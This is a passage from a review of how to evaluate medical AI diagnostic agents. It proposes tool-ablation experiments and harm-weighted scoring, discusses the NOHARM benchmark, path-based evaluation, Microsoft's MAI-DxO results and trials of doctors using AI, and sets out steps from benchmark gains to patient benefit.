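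### What the paper makes possible

He and colleagues report the single-attempt and majority scores beside best@5 in both Alzheimer's tables. Without those scores, many of the problems above would not be visible. They also describe how they split the data for the MRI network and give the number of questions in each task.

MedOrch records every tool call and its result, so doctors and researchers can see which evidence the agent used. This makes some errors easier to find, though it doesn't ensure that a diagnosis is correct. Researchers can also add a tool by describing it to the backbone model, without retraining. The same design worked with brain scans, chest X-rays and hospital records, which supports the paper's claim of flexibility better than its claim of higher accuracy.

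### An experiment to measure the tools' contribution

The following experiment would measure what each tool adds to Alzheimer's diagnosis.

Each person should appear in the test cases once, at one visit, and none of their scans should have been used to train the MRI network. The database should contain nothing recorded after that visit and no diagnoses from any visit. The main version should also hide the MMSE, all CDR scores, the story-recall score and the daily-activities questionnaire from every arm. A second version, with those scores restored, would show how much accuracy depends on them.

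ADNI also performs brain autopsies on participants who agreed to this before they died. The autopsies would provide a reference diagnosis that doesn't depend on the test scores, although they show whether the disease was in the brain, not whether the person had dementia at a particular visit.

All arms with a language model should use the same backbone, harness and step limit. If the backbone accepts images, each of these arms should also receive the same MRI slices.

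| Arm | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Every combination of search, record query and MRI tool, including none (8 arms) | Each tool's effect, alone and alongside the others |
| Full information: the whole permitted record and the MRI tool's output in the prompt | The cost of having to find the facts |
| MRI network alone | Whether the language model improves on the tool |
| No tools, with as much computation as the complete system | The effect of extra reasoning |

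The guideline collection should count as part of search, since it also supplies general medical knowledge. The code tool should be either on in all the language-model arms or off in all of them.

**Analysis.** The main score should be accuracy in a single attempt, averaged over three runs per person. The researchers should specify three comparisons in advance, each between the complete system and the same system without one tool (search, record queries or the MRI tool). They should correct the p-values for three tests and publish how many diagnoses each tool corrected and how many it made wrong. The other arms would help explain the results.

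If a tool changes whether the diagnosis is right in 20% of cases, detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power after correction for the three tests takes about 830 people. A cohort the size of Nguyen and colleagues' would leave about 650 others to train the MRI network. The researchers should then repeat the main comparisons on patients from ordinary clinics. Hou and colleagues tested their agent on 679 patients from two Chinese hospitals. A similar set would show whether a gain measured in ADNI's research volunteers also appears elsewhere.

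## What a benchmark gain shows about patient safety

Accuracy counts every wrong diagnosis equally, so two systems with the same score can pose very different risks to patients. Suppose researchers test two invented systems on 1,000 emergency patients:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks correctly diagnosed (of 50) | 20 | 50 |
| Minor rashes correctly diagnosed (of 50) | 50 | 20 |
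| Other conditions correctly diagnosed (of 900) | 810 | 810 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |

System A misses 30 heart attacks. System B gives 30 people the wrong name for a rash that would clear up without treatment. Researchers can make the difference visible by giving each kind of error a weight:

harm score = sum of (errors of each kind × weight for that kind)

If a missed heart attack has a weight of 100 and a missed rash a weight of 1, System A scores 3,000 on these two conditions and System B scores 30, where lower is better. Doctors would disagree about the exact weights, but almost any sensible choice puts System B ahead.

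A tool can increase both accuracy and harm. Suppose web search corrects 15 of System B's rash diagnoses but makes it miss 5 heart attacks that it used to catch. Accuracy rises from 88% to 89%, while the harm score rises from 30 to 515. A paper that reported 15 corrected answers and 5 new errors without naming the diseases would still make the tool look good.

The rate of dangerous errors is hard to estimate because they are rare. If a system makes none in 198 cases, its true rate could still be about 1.5%, since the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. In a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year, that would be about 750 dangerous errors.

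Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure the system was. Suppose two systems both diagnose indigestion in a man with a heart attack. One reports 55% confidence and recommends an ECG before he goes home, while the other reports 99% confidence and recommends antacids. Both answers score zero, although the first would probably lead to the right diagnosis. Researchers can check whether confidence matches accuracy by grouping diagnoses by the system's stated confidence. About 90% of the diagnoses given with 90% confidence should be right. A search tool makes the match worse if citations raise the system's confidence more than its accuracy.

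Unnecessary tests don't lower accuracy and may raise it. An agent that orders a CT scan for every breathless patient will find more blood clots in the lungs, but it will also expose many people to radiation, and some of them will have harmless findings that lead to further procedures.

### A benchmark that grades harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that measures potential harm directly. It evaluates advice on managing a patient, including tests, medicines and follow-up as well as diagnosis. Its 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to ask a specialist about a patient. The researchers changed details to protect the patients' identities. They also made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, for 1,100 tasks in total.

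The scoring works as follows:

1. Eight language models proposed both good and bad actions for each case. A doctor merged the duplicates, which reduced 17,278 proposals to 4,249.
2. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action on a nine-point scale. The scale combines whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm with how severe the harm could be.
3. An LLM judge compares the tested model's advice with the list of rated actions.
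4. Recommending an inappropriate action is an error of commission. Leaving out an appropriate one is an error of omission.

For a simple urinary infection, the appropriate actions might include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Prescribing opioids for the pain would be an error of commission.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and 4 commercial tools that retrieve medical literature for doctors. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm. They also scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system's rate was therefore only about a third lower than the rate for doing nothing, while the best system's was about 92% lower.

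More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A diagnosis benchmark would miss most such omissions, because a model can name the right disease and still leave out an urgent test or referral.

These rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as though it were complete, not how many patients were injured. They are higher because the judge often marked an action as missing when the advice only implied it, and because many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might have arranged anyway. Counting an error as severe only if all three doctors had rated it severe lowers the rates.

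The retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error, but this result doesn't measure the gain from retrieval because the products also differ in their underlying models and instructions. The instructions evidently matter, because a prompt that asked for complete advice improved the general-purpose models and made the retrieval tools worse. A controlled test of search could count severe errors of omission and commission in each arm.

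Detecting a change in severe errors takes many cases. Suppose search halves the rate of severe error from 3% to 1.5%, by preventing severe errors in 2% of cases and causing them in 0.5%. By the formula for paired results, detecting that change with 80% power takes about 870 independent cases. NOHARM has too few, because all 1,100 of its tasks come from the same 100 cases.

### How well accuracy predicts harm

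The first version of the NOHARM paper, from December 2025, compared 31 models' safety scores with their scores on existing benchmarks of medical knowledge and general ability. The correlations were between 0.61 and 0.64, so the benchmark scores accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in safety between models. A model with a high score on medical questions is likely to be safer than one with a low score, but there will be many exceptions.

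That correlation is across different models, and better models differ from worse ones in many ways that adding a search engine doesn't change. So it can't show whether a tool that raises one model's accuracy also makes that model safer.

Using language models to grade harm would be cheaper than using doctors, but less reliable. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of models gives 35 scores to each of 2,849 answers to medical questions. The paper cites a study by Nasser in which different models' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, of only about 0.04. Averaging a panel's scores reduces random disagreement but not errors that all its members share. NOHARM's judge has an easier task, because doctors have already rated the harm and it only has to find the matching action. It agreed closely with doctors on that task (kappa above 0.8).

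### Judging the whole path

NOHARM scores a single written reply, but an agent takes many steps before it gives a diagnosis. Some of those steps can harm the patient even if the diagnosis is right.

A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis gives an agent full marks for a correct answer, even if the agent ordered risky or unnecessary tests to reach it. Suppose two agents both correctly diagnose acute heart failure in the 71-year-old woman with breathlessness. The first asks about chest pain, then requests a heart tracing, a BNP test and a chest X-ray. The second suspects a blood clot and orders a CT scan with contrast dye, without checking whether her kidneys can tolerate the dye. The scan shows no clot, so the agent orders a second scan, then a BNP test, and reaches the same diagnosis.

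Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that benchmarks for agents should assess the whole sequence of decisions. They propose three measures:

- Action appropriateness is whether the agent takes sensible steps at the right time. The second agent ordered the BNP test last, when it would have been more useful at the start.
- Process safety is whether it avoids dangerous steps and remembers essential checks, such as the kidney test before the contrast dye.
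- Resource stewardship is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures, referrals and costs. Computing is a cost too, and the agent that Liu and colleagues tested used nearly 12 times as many tokens as its backbone alone.

Scoring the steps an agent takes to reach a diagnosis can also show how a tool causes harm. If web search leads an agent to order tests for every rare disease it reads about, the final diagnosis may still be correct, and only a record of the steps would show the unnecessary tests.

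Agreeing on which paths are acceptable is difficult, because doctors can disagree about even one reference diagnosis and a path contains many decisions. If a case has ten steps, with two reasonable choices at each, there are 1,024 reasonable paths. That is too many to list, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues recommend defining a range of acceptable practice. Panels from several specialties would set the limits using guidelines, simulated patients and records of actual care.

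The limits could be rules about individual steps. For the breathless woman, a panel might require an early heart tracing, forbid contrast dye without a kidney test unless the need is urgent, and leave the order of the other tests open.

Each source for these rules has weaknesses. Records of actual care reflect doctors' bad habits, and guidelines may not cover a patient with several illnesses. Developers may train an agent to satisfy the rules without helping the patient, for example by asking about every warning sign in every case. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues recognize this last risk.

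Path scores could also penalize an agent that diagnoses better than the doctors who wrote the rules. The MIRA agent, for example, requested more blood tests than the physicians did, and its diagnoses were correct more often. A strict limit on tests would lower MIRA's path score, whether or not the extra tests explain its higher accuracy. The path score should appear beside diagnostic accuracy so that readers can see when the two conflict.

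How strict the rules should be depends on the agent's job. If an agent suggests clinical trials to a meeting of cancer specialists, an odd suggestion is tolerable because the specialists can ignore it. An agent that orders tests by itself needs much stricter limits.

### MAI-DxO compared with doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the best-known attempt to measure the accuracy and cost of a diagnostic path together and compare both with doctors' results. It is mainly a harness that coordinates several AI agents, which act as a panel of doctors to question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

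Nori and colleagues introduced MAI-DxO in a 2025 preprint, along with SDBench, a benchmark made from 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. SDBench adds up the estimated cost of the tests a system orders. Without that, a system could improve its score by ordering every test. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly, compared with 19.9% for 21 American and British doctors.

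The doctors were generalists who worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Microsoft said it wanted a fair comparison with raw human performance. Search could also have let a doctor find the published case and read the answer. But doctors don't normally work under these conditions, so the result exaggerated MAI-DxO's advantage over a generalist at work.

The version that *Science* published on October 22, 2026 deals with part of this problem. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

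| | Complex journal cases | Typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors with textbooks and online references | 36% | – |
| Doctors without references | 22% | – |
| Doctors (access to references not stated) | – | 47% |

References raised the doctors' scores on the complex cases by 14 points, but each doctor worked alone, and the study did not include specialists or teams. A generalist would normally refer these patients, so the doctors' score of 36% is a poor estimate of how often the health system would reach the right diagnosis.

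MAI-DxO led the doctors by 47 points on the journal's cases and by 33 on the new emergency cases. The smaller lead is still large, which also counters the objection that the journal's cases are unusually strange.

Most of that lead came from the underlying model. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the scores of several backbones with a short, simple prompt and with MAI-DxO:

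| Backbone and cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, complex cases | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5, complex cases | 72% | Almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, complex cases | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | About 85% | About 85% |

On the complex cases, GPT-5 alone scored 43 percentage points higher than the doctors with references. MAI-DxO added about 4 more points, or roughly 12 of the 304 cases. On the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary practice, it added almost nothing to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

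A large part of GPT-5.5's gain of almost 15 points comes from a low baseline, since it scored 7 points lower than GPT-5 when both worked alone. A better prompt might have raised that baseline without any panel of agents. The 2025 preprint reported an average gain of 11 points across models from several companies, but the gains in this table vary too widely for an average to predict what MAI-DxO would add to the next model.

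Test costs are clearer evidence that the harness helped. GPT-5 alone ordered tests worth about $8,400 per complex case, and MAI-DxO reduced this by about $3,000 while slightly raising accuracy. Сизов describes these sums as the cost of running the AI, but they match SDBench's estimates of test costs. A version that Microsoft tuned for cost scored 81%. The dollar figures are estimates for simulated patients. They don't include the cost of following up a false alarm or show what a hospital would save.

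Neither version of the study measured what happened to patients, because the patients had left the hospital long before the test. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which patients receive their usual care. Those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

### When people use the models

In a hospital or at home, a person usually decides what to do with a model's answer. A benchmark tests the model alone, so it misses errors that can occur when the person leaves out facts the model needs or doesn't act on a correct answer.

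In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
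|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the control group. Some gave the model an incomplete description, and others left its correct suggestion out of their answer. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical question benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. Still, the models already scored 95% on their own, and a tool that raised that score to 97% would not have addressed these failures.

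Trials with doctors, who can describe a case better than the public can, have had mixed results. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American generalists each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases. They did two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI. Their plans scored higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the arm that didn't.

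The gain was modest, and the doctors with AI still scored below the best models alone. They exchanged only 1.8 rounds of messages with GPT-5.4 on average and left out many appropriate actions it suggested. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's, so the doctors and the model evidently made different mistakes.

Doctors who actually used AI did better still than those who didn't, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the doctors chose whether to use it. Those who did may have been more careful or more interested in the task.

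The ALLIANCE trial, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, found that AI did not make doctors' diagnoses more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 82 doctors from seven hospitals diagnosed complex rheumatology cases, first alone and then with help. One group used Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system, and the other used conventional search.

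| | Before help | After help | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Conventional search | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Doctors' accuracy rose by 11 points with Prof. Valmed and by the same amount, within a point, with search. The headline that AI did not improve accuracy therefore means that the software was no better than search, which is a harder comparison than no help.

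The trial was also too small to rule out a useful difference. The percentages are consistent with three cases per doctor, with 42 doctors in the software group and 40 in the search group. On that assumption, each group went from 28 correct answers to 42. The software group's final score was 1.7 percentage points lower than the search group's, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −14 to +10. The interval would be wider if answers from the same doctor tend to be similar. The software did cut the average time per case by more than half. That could help patients if doctors spent the saved time on them, but the trial did not test this.

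The two trials scored different tasks and used different assistants, which could explain the results. Wu and colleagues scored the completeness of a plan, and a chatbot can easily supply a forgotten test or follow-up visit. Kremer and colleagues scored a single diagnosis in difficult cases, where the doctor has to recognize the right answer among plausible ones. Neither trial compared the same assistant with and without a particular tool, so neither measured what a tool adds to a doctor's decisions.

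A more accurate system can also make doctors less watchful, a problem known as automation bias. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases and the doctor catches half of its errors, so 10% of patients receive a wrong diagnosis. A tool then raises the system's accuracy to 90%, but the doctor trusts it more and catches only one error in ten. The share of patients who receive a wrong diagnosis falls by only 1 point, to 9%, even though accuracy on the benchmark rose by 10 points.

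A doctor's mistakes can also mislead a model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that when a prompt included a clinician's mistaken reasoning, diagnostic accuracy fell and models repeated harmful next steps that the clinician had suggested. Keeping only the steps that a model gave in most of its repeated runs helped considerably, and 10 of the 21 models then no longer repeated any of the steps graded as potentially fatal. A test of record access should therefore include cases in which an earlier doctor's note is wrong, since the tool will pass that note to the model.

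### From a benchmark gain to patient benefit

A hypothetical example shows how much a benchmark gain can differ from the benefit to patients. On a benchmark, a search tool corrects 12% of a system's diagnoses and makes another 4% wrong, for a gain of 8 percentage points. A hospital then uses the system for 1,000 patients, and the tool works exactly as well as it did in the test.

| | Diagnoses the tool corrects | Diagnoses the tool spoils |
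|---|---|---|
| Patients affected | 120 | 40 |
| The system's answer changes the doctor's diagnosis | 20 | 8 |
| The new diagnosis changes the treatment | 10 | 4 |
| The patient's health is better or worse as a result | 5 better | 2 worse |

The numbers are much lower in the second row mainly because the doctor had already reached the right diagnosis for most of these patients. The benchmark gain means 80 more correct answers per 1,000 patients, but only 3 more patients are helped than harmed. In a clinic with no specialist nearby, doctors might need the system's help more often, and the benefit could be much larger.

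Each step from the benchmark to the patient needs its own evidence:

| What has to be true | How it can fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool caused the gain | The arms differed in information, prompt or computation | A controlled comparison on one backbone |
| The new errors are no more dangerous than the old ones | The tool corrects rashes and spoils heart attacks | Harm grading by doctors |
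| The gain appears among the hospital's own patients | Diseases, records or scanners differ | Past local cases, then silent running |
| People make better decisions with the tool | They ignore good advice or accept bad advice | A randomized trial with users |
| Better decisions improve health | No effective treatment exists, or it would have started anyway | A randomized trial that follows patients |
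| The benefit lasts | The model, the tools or the patients change | Continuous monitoring |

Past cases from real records are a reasonable start. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that included actual emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess. An OpenAI model often matched or outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested from the records that lupus explained a patient's illness. But the patient had already received treatment, so the model's answer could not help or harm anyone.

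In silent running, the system works on live cases while its answers stay hidden from patients and staff. Researchers compare the answers with the diagnoses that doctors eventually reach. This tests things that a fixed set of cases can't, such as whether blood results arrive in time, whether the record query works when entries are missing, and how often the system fails to answer. To measure a tool's effect, the hospital can run the system on every patient both with and without the tool. Silent running is safe because nobody acts on the answers, but for the same reason it can't show whether people would use them well.

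Microsoft's planned study is close to this stage but not fully silent, because patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and those conversations might change what they later tell the doctor.

The next step is a small study in which the system takes part in care under close supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports a study in a working primary care clinic. Google has also studied its AMIE system during real visits, with doctors supervising the conversations live.

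DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, is a reporting guideline for these early live studies. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Among other things, researchers should report:

- what the system is for, who used it and what training they had
- which version they tested, and any changes during the study
- how often users followed its advice
- errors, malfunctions and any harm to patients
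- how easy the system was to use, and how it fitted into the work

The guideline covers what a paper should disclose and doesn't set a safety standard for systems. It also predates agents that choose their own tools. A paper on such an agent should define the system's version by all its parts, including the backbone model, the prompts, the list of tools, the search engine and the date of the database. If the search company changes its ranking halfway through the study, the results before and after the change come from two different systems.

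A randomized trial can show whether the system changes doctors' decisions and patients' health. The control group should have what doctors would otherwise use, which usually includes ordinary search. To measure what a tool adds, the trial should give both groups the same assistant and switch the tool on for only one of them. Randomizing whole clinics or periods of time may work better than randomizing patients, because a doctor who learns something from a search for one patient may apply it to the next. The trial should count harms such as missed emergencies, unnecessary procedures and delays in treatment, as well as correct diagnoses. The CONSORT-AI guideline covers how to report such trials.

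Once the system is in use, the hospital has to keep checking it. A new version of the backbone may benefit less from the tool or call it differently, a laboratory may change its codes, and a new scanner may produce images unlike those the imaging tool was trained on. Staff can rerun a fixed set of local cases after every change, with the tool on and off, and review a random sample of live diagnoses each month. They should also investigate every case in which a doctor changed a correct diagnosis after reading the system's answer, because the tool may have harmed those patients.
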